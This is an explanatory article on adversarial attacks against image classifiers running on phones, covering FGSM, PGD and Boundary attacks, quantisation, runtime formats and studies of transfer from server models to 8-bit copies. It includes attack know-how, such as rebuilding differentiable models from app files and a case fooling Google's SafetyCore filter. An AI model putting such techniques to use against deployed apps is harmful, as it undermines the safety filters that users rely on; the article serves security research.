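# Adversarial examples against image classifiers on phones: TensorFlow Lite, Core ML and quantised models

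## What is an adversarial example, and how does an image classifier get onto a phone?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a faint pattern spread over a whole picture of a dog can make an image classifier output "tabby cat", although a person still sees a dog. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have mostly attacked classifiers on servers, where the model runs in the form its developers trained. To put a classifier on a phone, the developer converts the trained model to a compact format, often replaces its 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, and packs the result into an app with a mobile runtime, the software that executes the converted model. Google's runtime, TensorFlow Lite, had reached more than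 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices by September 2024, according to Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024).

The phone's copy therefore computes almost the same function as the server's model. An image that fools the server's model may or may not fool the copy, and the conversion may make the copy harder to fool or only harder to study. Few of the published experiments on this ran on a phone. Many ran on microcontrollers or on servers that simulate the integer version. An attack's success rate is thus hard to interpret without knowing where inference (running the trained model) took place, which model the attacker worked against, and how large a change to the image the attacker allowed.

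### How an attack finds its perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Experimenters limit it with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is usually the most that any single pixel value may change. A typical image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a budget of 8 lets each number rise or fall by at most 8. Many papers first divide pixel values by 255, which makes the same budget 0.031. For a model that takes inputs between −1 and 1, it is 0.063. An ε reported without its scale can therefore be misread by a factor of at least two, and sometimes 255.

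The simplest attack in wide use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, give in one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and J the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up a little. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

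These small steps add up because an image has so many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and the gradient has one entry for each. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries. If they average 0.001 in absolute value, an ε of 0.01 raises the loss by about 1.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, so a rise of 1.5 reduces that probability from 90% to about 20%.

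FGSM measures the slope once, at the original image, and takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings back any pixel value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attacker increases the loss. PGD normally starts from a random point within the budget. The basic iterative method, which Eslami Abyane and Hemmati ran for ten iterations, is essentially the same loop started from the unaltered image. With the same budget, the repeated steps usually find a stronger perturbation than FGSM, at least against the model whose gradients the attacker used.

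The Boundary attack needs only the predicted label, not gradients or scores. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the original, and moves towards the original in small steps. Each step combines a random sideways move, at right angles to the direction of the original, with a short move towards it, and the attack keeps only steps that leave the image misclassified. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati allowed 5,000 steps and had to rerun the procedure three times before every image had an adversarial version. Because the attack makes the perturbation as small as it can instead of keeping it within a fixed ε, its success rate is of little use without a measured distance from the original.

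These attacks were all untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce a particular label, such as the phone owner's identity in a face-recognition lock, and is generally harder.

The success rate is the share of tested images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Counting images that the model already misclassifies without the attack makes the rate too high. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati drew 3,000 images at random from those that all their server-side models had labelled correctly. A test on a converted copy needs images that the copy itself labels correctly, because conversion alone can change a few labels.

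### What the attacker has to work with

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use the target model's structure, weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the target's outputs, or no access to the target at all. An attacker who can see the outputs can query the model repeatedly, either estimating the gradient from small changes in its scores or, as in the Boundary attack, using only the label. An attacker who can't see them can still use a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target, which is called transfer.

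*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways earlier researchers obtained a surrogate for a phone model. One group searched the web for a public model with similar features. Another queried the phone model and trained a substitute on its outputs. Both approaches depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the target, and a close match is often hard to find.

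An attacker who has the original server model is in a much better position. Running PGD on that model is a white-box attack against the server. Showing the resulting images to the phone's integer copy is a transfer attack against the phone, using a surrogate about as close to its target as a surrogate can be. The two results can differ, so if a paper labels its attack only "white-box", readers can't tell which one was measured.

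### From a trained network to a file on a phone

MobileNetV2 is a convenient example because it was designed for mobile devices and Google uses it in its introductory code. It is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. A developer either trains it on a server or downloads it already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati put its size at around 14 MB, against close to 100 MB for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, which they also tested. At this stage it is a float model, meaning that its weights and activations are all 32-bit floating-point numbers. The weights are fixed by training, and the activations are the intermediate values that the network computes anew for each image.

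A converter then rewrites the model for the runtime. Google supplies converters for models from TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, the frameworks most developers use for training, and Apple supplies Core ML Tools for its Core ML format. Conversion to Google's format produces a float model unless the developer requests quantisation. Google's *Post-training quantization* recommends starting with a float model so that developers who later see odd results can tell rounding errors from other faults.

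The app first converts a photograph into the input the network expects. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels, cropped the central 224 by 224 square, and rescaled the colour values. Their TensorFlow version of MobileNetV2 took values between −1 and 1, while their PyTorch version subtracted a separate average for each colour channel, so two models with the same name are not always interchangeable. The app writes the resulting 150,528 numbers into an input buffer, and the runtime executes the network. The network outputs 1,000 scores, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Google measured 2.8 milliseconds for one pass of MobileNetV2 on the graphics processor of a Samsung Galaxy S24. At that speed, a Boundary attack of 5,000 steps, with one prediction per step, would need about 14 seconds of computing, so prediction time does not protect the model from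 an attacker who can query it freely.

### Eight-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones

Quantisation stores a model's numbers as small integers, usually of 8 bits, which allow only 256 different values. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* defines the mapping as

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the distance between neighbouring representable values, and the zero point is the integer that represents a real zero. For example, if a layer's activations run from −1.0 to 4.1, spreading that range over the integers from −128 to 127 gives a scale of 5.1 / 255 = 0.02 and a zero point of −78. An activation of 1.337 becomes 1.337 / 0.02 = 66.85, which rounds to 67, and adding the zero point gives the stored integer −11. Converting back gives 0.02 × (−11 + 78) = 1.34, an error of 0.003. The error is never more than half a step, here 0.01, for activations within the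 range, but it has no limit for those outside, because they are clipped to the nearest end of the range. An activation of 5.0 therefore comes back as 4.1.

Weights follow a stricter rule, with integers from −127 to 127 and a zero point fixed at 0. The reason lies in the arithmetic. A layer mostly multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products. If qₐ and q_w are the stored integers, sₐ and s_w the scales, and zₐ the zero point of the activations, the sum is

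sₐ · s_w · ( Σ qₐ q_w − zₐ Σ q_w )

The second term contains only constants, so the runtime can compute it in advance. A non-zero zero point for the weights would add a term that changes with every image, which would slow the model down. The weights of a convolution can also have a separate scale for each output channel, whereas the activations of a layer share one scale. Google says that separate scales for the weights improve accuracy considerably.

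Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In Google's specification, the softmax has an integer output with a fixed scale of 1/256, so a fully integer classifier that ends with one can report probabilities only in steps of about 0.4 percentage points. An attacker who estimates gradients by changing pixels slightly and watching the probability will often see no change. The Boundary attack reads only the label, so it does not depend on those steps.

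Developers can quantise a model in several ways, but studies tend to call them all "quantised". Post-training quantisation starts from a trained floating-point model. In its dynamic-range form, the converter turns only the weights into 8-bit integers. According to Google, the activations stay in memory as floating-point numbers, but where the runtime has an integer version of an operation, it converts them to 8 bits just before the calculation and back afterwards. The runtime works out the activations' range from each image, so developers don't have to supply sample data.

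Static post-training quantisation, which Google calls full integer quantisation, also fixes the activation ranges beforehand. The developer runs a set of sample images through the model, and the converter records the smallest and largest values at each point and uses them to calculate the scales. Google suggests about 100 to 500 samples; Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used 1,000. Two developers who start with the same weights but use different sample images end up with slightly different integer models. By default, the converted model keeps floating-point inputs and outputs and uses floating-point arithmetic for operations that have no integer version. A stricter setting uses integers throughout, for microcontrollers and integer-only accelerators.

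In quantisation-aware training, the developer inserts nodes that imitate the rounding while the network is still being trained, so the weights adapt to it. Google advises this when post-training quantisation reduces accuracy too much.

Half precision, or float16, is milder than any of these. It stores the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which halves the file size, while 8-bit weights cut it to about a quarter. MobileNetV2 shrinks from roughly 14 MB to 7 MB with float16, or to 3.5 MB with 8-bit weights.

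### What the phone holds, and what it lacks

A .tflite file is a FlatBuffer, a compact binary format that a program can read without unpacking it first. It contains the network's weights and its structure, operation by operation, and Zhou and colleagues note that anyone with Google's published schema can convert it to readable text. For Apple's models, Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, distinguishes the editable .mlmodel file, the newer .mlpackage, which wraps such a file and keeps some metadata outside it, and the compiled .mlmodelc, which is the form that reaches users. The compiled model is a folder that comes inside the app or is downloaded at first launch. It must also contain the structure and weights, because the phone has to run the network without a server. An outsider can inspect it with some effort unless the developer has encrypted it.

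The same model file can run on different processors. Google's runtime uses the phone's central processor (CPU) by default. A component called a delegate can run the operations it supports on a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processor instead, leaving the rest on the CPU. According to Google, the app logs a warning when this happens, but its code receives no error to react to. MobileNetV2 can run entirely on the GPU, while the image classifiers ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny can run there only in part. Google's Core ML delegate, which gives access to the neural processor in iPhones, accepts only floating-point models, so an 8-bit model given to it runs entirely on the CPU.

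A delegate also changes the arithmetic. Google's GPU delegate computes only in floating point. Given an 8-bit model, it converts the weights back to floating point once, at the start, and imitates the integer version's rounding between operations. Google's reference for Android and its *TensorFlowLiteSwift Framework Reference* for iOS give different default precisions for float models.

| Model file | On the CPU | On the GPU, through Google's original delegates |
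|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 32-bit floating point | Android: half precision allowed by default; iOS: 32-bit by default |
| Float16 weights | Weights expanded to 32 bits by default | Can compute directly in 16 bits |
| Full 8-bit integer | Integer arithmetic | Floating point, with simulated rounding |

One .tflite file can give slightly different scores on an Android phone and an iPhone, or on two processors in the same phone. Google's specification allows hardware makers to deviate from bit-exact results.

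Neither processor gives an attacker a gradient. During training, a framework runs the network forwards, keeps the activations, and then works backwards from the loss, applying a derivative rule for each operation. An inference-only runtime has only the forward pass because it doesn't need the rest. Zhou and colleagues point out that TensorFlow Lite offers no interface for gradients or intermediate outputs, and that PyTorch and TensorFlow have no differentiable version of TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit operations. Differentiating the rounding would be of little use anyway, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Core ML is a partial exception because Apple lets apps retrain or fine-tune a model on the device, but this adjusts the model's weights, and an attacker wants the gradient with respect to the image.

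Eslami Abyane and Hemmati made all their adversarial images on a server and copied them to the phone as lossless PNG files. They cited the lack of white-box information on the phone and the amount of computation required. Gradients are unavailable on the phone only because of the software. The model file contains all the weights, and Zhou and colleagues rebuilt differentiable models from most of the .tflite files they collected.

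### The runtimes in late 2026

Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, short for Lite Runtime, on 4 September 2024 and left the .tflite format unchanged. The older packages still work, but Google adds new features only to LiteRT. The maintainers also plan to drop the tf.lite module from future TensorFlow packages for Python, according to *TensorFlow 2.20 Sets the Stage for TensorFlow Lite's Deprecation*.

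LiteRT now has two programming interfaces: the Interpreter, carried over from TensorFlow Lite, and CompiledModel, which Google recommends for new work. CompiledModel lets developers choose the processor in a setting and handles delegates and fallbacks automatically. Wang, Parikh and colleagues announced in *LiteRT* (January 2026) that the runtime's GPU and neural-processor acceleration had moved from preview into the production release. On iOS, Google's LiteRT runtime exists only in nightly pre-release builds, and Google tells developers who use the TensorFlow Lite libraries for Swift and Objective-C to stay with them. Experiments that name "TensorFlow Lite" therefore describe a file format and an interface that apps still use, though a new Android app may run the same file through newer GPU code.

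In June 2026 Apple announced a second framework, Core AI, which InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) called the official successor to Core ML. But in *Core ML RIP?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said that the company still supports Core ML and recommends Core AI for generative models. Apple's *Core AI* documentation directs developers to Core ML for models other than neural networks, such as decision trees. An image classifier is a neural network but not a generative model, so the engineer's answer suggests using Core ML for it, while the documentation suggests Core AI.

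For now, the installed base favours Core ML, because Core AI requires version 27 of Apple's operating systems, while Core ML runs on all the earlier versions. Core AI also uses its own file format, .aimodel. It would complicate any future experiment because its tools can compress a model by quantisation or by palettisation, which replaces each weight with an index into a short table of shared values. According to InfoQ, the framework also adapts each model to the chip and system version when an app first loads it.

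## Do adversarial images made against a server model fool the same model on a phone?

Adversarial images made against a server model mostly fool the same model on a phone if the phone runs it in floating point. The evidence is a 2021 experiment in which Eslami Abyane and Hemmati gave the same adversarial images to models on a server and to converted copies on a phone. For nearly every combination of model and attack, the success rate was about the same on both. When they quantised the models to 8-bit integers, the success rate fell by a few percentage points for most gradient attacks and by much more for the Boundary attack. They concluded that quantisation can serve as a low-overhead defence. Their experiment can't establish that, because they made all the images against floating-point models, not quantised ones.

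### The same files on a server and on an HTC U11

They attacked six float models, the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They ran FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which repeats FGSM) and the Boundary attack on each model, with a budget ε of 0.005 for FGSM and BIM. Every run started from the same 3,000 ImageNet images, which produced 18 sets of adversarial images. On a server with an Nvidia V100 graphics card, FGSM and BIM took minutes per set, while the Boundary attack took 1 to 7.5 hours.

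The researchers saved the images as PNG files and copied them to an HTC U11, an Android 9 phone with a Snapdragon 835 chip. A test app ran the images through TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile and calculated the success rate. They had started with an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, but switched to a real phone because quantised models ran more slowly than float ones on the emulator. TensorFlow had optimised its integer code only for phone processors.

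FGSM fooled the float TensorFlow Lite versions of MobileNetV2 on 77% of the 3,000 images, ResNet50 on 74.27% and InceptionV3 on 55.8%. BIM did better than FGSM in every case, and the Boundary attack did worse than both. All the server models had labelled every original image correctly, so the set probably contains few difficult pictures. Success rates might be higher on a less selected set.

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati concluded that more complex models resist attacks better. The evidence is weak because they compared only three architectures, and one of them, InceptionV3, also takes larger images (299 by 299 pixels) than the other two.

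Neither TensorFlow Lite nor PyTorch Mobile was consistently more robust. Against FGSM and BIM, TensorFlow Lite did better with MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, and PyTorch Mobile did better with InceptionV3. Against the Boundary attack, the order was reversed for all three models. The same pattern appeared on the server, so it probably came from the trained models, which differ between TensorFlow and PyTorch, rather than from the phone software.

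The attacks' success rates against each server model and its float copy on the phone were equal or very close in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both exceptions involved the Boundary attack. It was slightly less successful on the phone against InceptionV3 in TensorFlow Lite, and its success rate against MobileNetV2 in PyTorch Mobile was 12.5 percentage points lower on the phone than on the server, a difference of 375 images.

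Eslami Abyane and Hemmati do not explain the larger gap. Differences in the last digits of 32-bit arithmetic are probably too small to change so many labels. A slight difference in the converted model, or in how the app prepared the images, seems a more likely cause. Either would affect the Boundary attack most, because its images lie very close to the point where the model's label changes.

### What saving an image does to a perturbation

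A network computes with fractions, but common image files store whole numbers. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 101.275, a PNG file stores 101, so the change shrinks from 1.275 to 1. If the attack raises the value by only 0.3, the file stores 100 and the change is lost. PNG's lossless compression doesn't prevent this, because the values are rounded before they are compressed.

Both examples assume rounding to the nearest whole number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, describe two other rules in use, which drop the fraction or always round up. If the software drops the fraction, a pixel lowered from 100 to 99.7 becomes 99, while one raised from 100 to 100.3 goes back to 100. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati don't state which rule their software used.

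Rounding pixel values to whole numbers matters more when the perturbation is small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely affects FGSM at an ε of 0.1, which is 25.5 pixel levels. Their own attack looks for much smaller changes, so they had to account for rounding.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 published attack tools without a phone, counting successes before and after converting the images to whole pixel levels. On 100 ImageNet images, BIM succeeded every time, both before and after conversion. The Boundary attack's success rate fell from 100% to 28%, and that of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to 10%. The tools attacked different models, and Bu and colleagues ran targeted attacks wherever a tool allowed it, which is a stricter test than Eslami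 Abyane and Hemmati's. The percentages therefore don't rank the attacks fairly, but the change within each tool still indicates how much conversion affected it.

The two attacks that lost most try to make the perturbation as small as possible, so they stop just past the point where the label changes. A test by Bu and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran BIM in Foolbox, the attack library that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati later used. At that time, Foolbox followed each successful attack with a search between the adversarial image and the original for the point where the label changed. With this search, conversion to whole numbers destroyed 90% of BIM's successes, whereas the original version of BIM had lost none. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati seem to have run BIM without the search, because their BIM images still did better than FGSM after saving. They also cite the paper on *Foolbox Native*,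 a faster reimplementation, and according to its documentation only the older Foolbox searches for the smallest perturbation.

This also explains why Eslami Abyane and Hemmati measured success rates well below 100% for the Boundary attack. The attack keeps only images that fool its target, so all of them should succeed before they are saved. The researchers attributed the lower rates to the conversion from 32-bit fractions to 8-bit pixels. The rates were low on the server too, so the server models must also have received the rounded images. For the float models, pixel rounding therefore doesn't distort the comparison between server and phone, because both started from the same files.

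An attacker can avoid much of the drop in success caused by rounding. When Bu and colleagues changed FGSM's budget for handwritten digits from 0.3, or 76.5 levels, to exactly 76 levels, the gap disappeared. Zhu and colleagues propose rounding each fractional pixel in the direction that raises the model's loss, instead of to the nearest whole number. They say this is particularly relevant to transfer attacks, because an attacker who works on a surrogate normally has to save the images before using them on the real target.

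### How large the perturbation was

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati don't give the pixel scale of their ε of 0.005. In the examples for *Foolbox Native*, ε is in the units of the input range the user declares, so the same perturbation limit is 0.03 for inputs from 0 to 1 and 0.03 × 255 for inputs from 0 to 255. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's preprocessing allows four readings of 0.005. For each reading, the table shows what happens to an FGSM image, in which every value moves by the full ε, if the original pixels are whole numbers and the software rounds to the nearest one.

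| Scale on which ε is 0.005 | Change in pixel levels | Change left in the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels divided by 255, from 0 to 1 | 1.275 | 1 |
| Inputs from −1 to 1 (TensorFlow's MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3) | 0.64 | 1 |
| Normalised inputs of the PyTorch models | about 0.29 | 0 |
| Inputs of TensorFlow's ResNet50, which only have the average colour subtracted | 0.005 | 0 |

The last two readings don't fit the results. On TensorFlow's ResNet50, the perturbed images fooled the phone 74.27% of the time, which could not have happened if the perturbation had vanished on saving. The evidence for PyTorch is indirect. Quantisation lowered the Boundary attack's success rate against InceptionV3 by 37.5 percentage points, so the rate must have been at least 37.5% before. FGSM did better than the Boundary attack in every case, so its perturbations must have survived saving there too.

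The scale from 0 to 1 is the only one of the four that could apply to all six models, so they almost certainly used it. If so, the saved FGSM images differ from the originals by about one level out of 255 in each colour value. The example in the *Foolbox Native* documentation allows six times as much. Float copies on a phone are thus vulnerable even to changes close to the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, and larger changes would probably fool them more often.

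### Whether quantisation is a cheap defence

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati then converted the models to 8-bit integers by static post-training quantisation and tested the same PNG files on the phone again. The success rate fell in all 18 combinations of attack, architecture and framework. The median fall was 3.55 percentage points for FGSM (about 107 of the 3,000 images), 2.43 for BIM and 23.77 for the Boundary attack. The smallest fall was 0.47 points, or 14 images, for BIM against PyTorch's ResNet50. The largest was 37.5 points, for the Boundary attack against PyTorch's InceptionV3, although in one summary they mistakenly call this figure a median.

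A statistical test on the paired results gave a p-value below 0.001, so the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The effect was modest, measuring 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

From this they concluded that quantisation can be "a very low-cost and straightforward defense mechanism". It adds little work, since developers quantise models anyway, and it can make them faster. On the HTC U11, quantising ResNet50 in TensorFlow Lite cut the time for 3,000 FGSM images from 1,003 seconds to 534. PyTorch's MobileNetV2 ran almost three times as fast once quantised.

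It is much less clear that quantisation is a defence. The median falls in success rate are small for the gradient attacks. If FGSM's success rate dropped by 3.55 points from any of the three TensorFlow Lite figures, more than half of the images would still fool the phone. The large falls occur with the Boundary attack, whose images any slight change can spoil. Saving them as PNG files had already spoiled many. A change of runtime is not considered a defence, yet moving MobileNetV2 from PyTorch to PyTorch Mobile, without any quantisation, lowered the attack's success rate by another 12.5 points.

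Eslami Abyane and Hemmati computed every perturbation on the float model, so they measured only transfer to the integer model. Their result applies to an attacker who does not correct for quantisation. An attacker who has the model file from the phone, or can query the phone, could adjust the image until the quantised model gives the wrong label. The experiment did not include this attack, so it does not show whether quantisation removes adversarial examples or only slightly changes which images work. Answering that requires attacking quantised models directly.

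They also tested FGSM and BIM with only one budget. The integer model may need only a slightly larger change before it gives a wrong label, and an attacker could make that change with little visible difference to the image. Testing a single budget can't show whether this is so. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested several perturbation sizes on small models for low-power devices, though again not on phones, and found that transfer from 32-bit float models to 16-bit and 8-bit integer ones depended heavily on the pairing of attack and model. This doesn't contradict Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's measurements, but it is a reason not to expect the same median falls for other networks.

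However, the researchers don't report how many of the 3,000 unaltered images the quantised copies got wrong, and any such error would probably count as a successful attack. Excluding those images would probably make the falls in attack success after quantisation somewhat larger than the published ones.

### One phone, and little since 2021

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used a single phone, arguing that robustness doesn't depend on the device if the library is the same. That is plausible for models that run on the phone's main processor, the only one that PyTorch Mobile supported at the time. It is less plausible for graphics and neural processors, where a delegate can change the arithmetic. They didn't test an iPhone, and they acknowledge that the results might not carry over to iOS. The three architectures they tested are all convolutional networks.

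Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in 2025 or 2026. Nobody seems to have made a controlled measurement of how well adversarial images transfer from a server to a phone for LiteRT, ExecuTorch (PyTorch's newer runtime for devices) or vision transformers. Much of the recent research on phones has instead studied attackers who start from an app's own model or a substitute for it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, describes several such attacks.

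The nearest recent test on a phone comes from Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*. SafetyCore is an Android service that Google Messages uses to detect and blur sensitive images. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt a float version of its 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model and used PGD to alter three harmless pictures. On a Pixel 6 with Android 15, Google Messages blurred all three and warned of explicit content.

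Perturbations made against a float model therefore fooled an 8-bit model inside a working app, on newer software than in the 2021 experiment. But three chosen pictures aren't enough to estimate a success rate, and the paper doesn't give the budget used to make them. The float model was also reconstructed from the phone's own file and wasn't the original from Google's servers. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the outputs of the reconstruction and the quantised model, which would make transfer between the two unusually easy. The rate could be lower for a server original that differs more from its quantised copy.

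*Breaking TinyML* (2026) also tested transfer to 8-bit hardware, but on much smaller devices than phones. The researchers trained surrogate models on the device's answers to 50,000 queries, then made adversarial images against the surrogates. The paper reports that these images worked about equally well on the 8-bit hardware and on full-precision models, and contrasts this with earlier reports of poor transfer to quantised models. That is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that the attack becomes less effective on full-precision models. Because the surrogates imitated the quantised device, the experiment doesn't test an attacker who has only the server's float model.

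A test that gives the same adversarial images to the same models in different runtimes on phones would first have to solve export failures and crashes, or leave some models out. *ExecuTorch* (2026) measured the speed, but not the robustness, of MobileNetV3, ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T, under several runtimes. Swin-T failed to export to LiteRT, and many LiteRT models crashed after loading the library for the graphics processor.

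## Why do some perturbations survive eight-bit quantisation and others not?

A perturbation usually survives 8-bit quantisation if it makes the model score the wrong label well above the right one. If the two scores are close, the small errors from rounding can reverse their order. This would explain why, in the 2021 phone experiment, quantisation lowered the success rates of FGSM and BIM by only a few percentage points but lowered the Boundary attack's by a median of about 24 points.

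*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) proposed two reasons why adversarial examples fail to transfer between float and quantised networks. A clean activation and its perturbed version can round to the same integer, which removes the perturbation. The gradients of the two networks can also point in different directions, so a change that raises one network's loss does little to the other's. Both causes are plausible, but neither seems to weaken a strong attack much at 8 bits. At lower precision, some of the poor transfer may come from training the networks separately.

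### How rounding erases some changes and enlarges others

Suppose a layer stores its activations with a scale of 0.05 and a zero point of 0. An activation of 1.020 becomes 1.020 / 0.05 = 20.4, which rounds to 20. If a perturbation raises the activation by 0.003, to 1.023, the result is 20.46, which also rounds to 20, so quantisation removes the change.

With a quantisation step of 0.05, an activation of 1.024 becomes 20.48 steps and rounds to 20. If a perturbation raises the activation by 0.003 to 1.027, it becomes 20.54 steps and rounds to 21. The next layer then receives 1.05 instead of 1.00, so rounding has turned a change of 0.003 into one of 0.05, almost 17 times as large.

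Rounding preserves the perturbation's average size but makes it uneven across activations. If activations are spread evenly between rounding thresholds 0.05 apart, a rise of 0.003 pushes 0.003 / 0.05 = 6% of them over a threshold. Those activations rise by the full 0.05 and the other 94% don't change, so the average rise is still 0.003.

The unevenness matters less when a layer adds up many activations. For a rounding step s and a smaller change d, the change in one activation after rounding has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(d(s − d)), here about 0.012. If a layer adds up n such activations with equal weights, the average effect grows in proportion to n, while the random deviations partly cancel and grow only with √n. The effect exceeds its own standard deviation once

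n > s/d − 1

In the example this takes about 16 activations, and convolutional layers often add up hundreds or thousands of products. With 4 bits, the same range has 15 steps instead of 255. Each step is then 0.85 wide, and the threshold rises to about 280 activations, or about 1,400 with 2 bits. The example simplifies real layers, whose weights differ and whose neighbouring activations are related. Still, the calculation suggests why 8-bit rounding seldom destroys a perturbation spread over a whole image, and why much coarser rounding might.

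Rounding the weights can cancel a perturbation's effect too. Suppose an attack raises one input by 0.01 and lowers another by 0.01, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The weighted sum rises by 0.002. If coarse rounding turns both weights into 0.5, the perturbation no longer changes the sum.

### Why stopping at the decision boundary is risky

Quantisation shifts a model's scores a little, in either direction, so it can change the label of an image near the decision boundary, where two labels have equal scores. Suppose the shifts are typically around 0.1. If the wrong label leads by only 0.01 on the float model, the quantised model will go back to the right label almost half the time, but it will almost never do so if the lead is 1.

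The Boundary attack produces adversarial examples that are barely past the decision boundary, whereas FGSM and BIM use their perturbation budget without searching for the boundary and often end well beyond it.

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the experimenter choose the lead. In the form that Bernhard and colleagues used, it searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max( Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i , −κ )

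Here ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Z_y is the network's score for the correct label before the softmax, the other Z_i are the scores for the wrong labels, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The second part falls as the highest wrong-label score rises relative to Z_y, and stops falling when that score exceeds Z_y by κ. After that, the attack can reduce the total only by shortening the perturbation. With κ = 0 the attack ends at the decision boundary, and with a larger κ it ends beyond it.

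In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured how much differences in random starting weights affect whether an adversarial image made against one network fools another. They trained ten float ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, changing only the starting weights. They then made adversarial images against each network and tried them on the other nine, using only images that both networks had originally labelled correctly.

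With κ = 0, only 3.85% of the images that fooled one network also fooled another. With κ = 30, 82.91% did, but the average length of the perturbation rose from 0.178 to 0.991. DeepFool, which also looks for the nearest boundary, transferred 5.52% of the time, compared with 89.89% for PGD with a budget of 8 pixel levels. This comparison involved no quantisation, so images close to the boundary are fragile under any small difference between two models.

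A high κ doesn't guarantee a long perturbation. When Ravikumar and colleagues trained the networks with a different optimiser, Adam, κ = 30 lengthened the perturbation to only 0.265, and 25.08% of the images transferred. Perhaps these networks produced larger scores, so a smaller change to the image was enough for a lead of 30.

### When gradients point in different directions

An attacker who uses a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, not the target's. For a small step of length r along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

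r · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 1, the surrogate's gradient is as useful as the target's own. If it is 0, a small step has almost no effect on the target's loss.

Bernhard and colleagues found cosines close to 0 between the gradients of networks with different bit widths on CIFAR-10, and the lowest values involved 1-bit networks. Their gradients for quantised networks were approximate because they used the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it left each value unchanged during backpropagation.

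Two gradients can be related even when their cosine is near 0, because images have so many dimensions. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, found an average cosine of 0.118 between the gradients of a float ResNet-34 and those of 16 other networks, some float and some quantised. A small step along the ResNet-34's gradient would therefore raise another network's loss about an eighth as much as an equally long step along that network's own gradient. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so the ResNet-34's gradient is much better than a random direction. A larger perturbation budget can partly make up for the smaller increase in loss.

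### Transfer to networks of one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues trained a float network and separate networks quantised to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, with the rounding applied during training. They left the first and last layers unquantised. They report no device, so the quantised networks were presumably simulated. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost 8 pixel levels. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each network still labelled correctly when the attacker had used the float network to create the perturbations.

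| Images | Float | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| FGSM | 12% | 40% | 41% | 58% |
| BIM | 7% | 26% | 32% | 64% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3% (κ = 0) | 32% (κ above 0) | 38% (κ above 0) | 64% (κ above 0) |
| ZOO | 0% | 83% | 84% | 77% |

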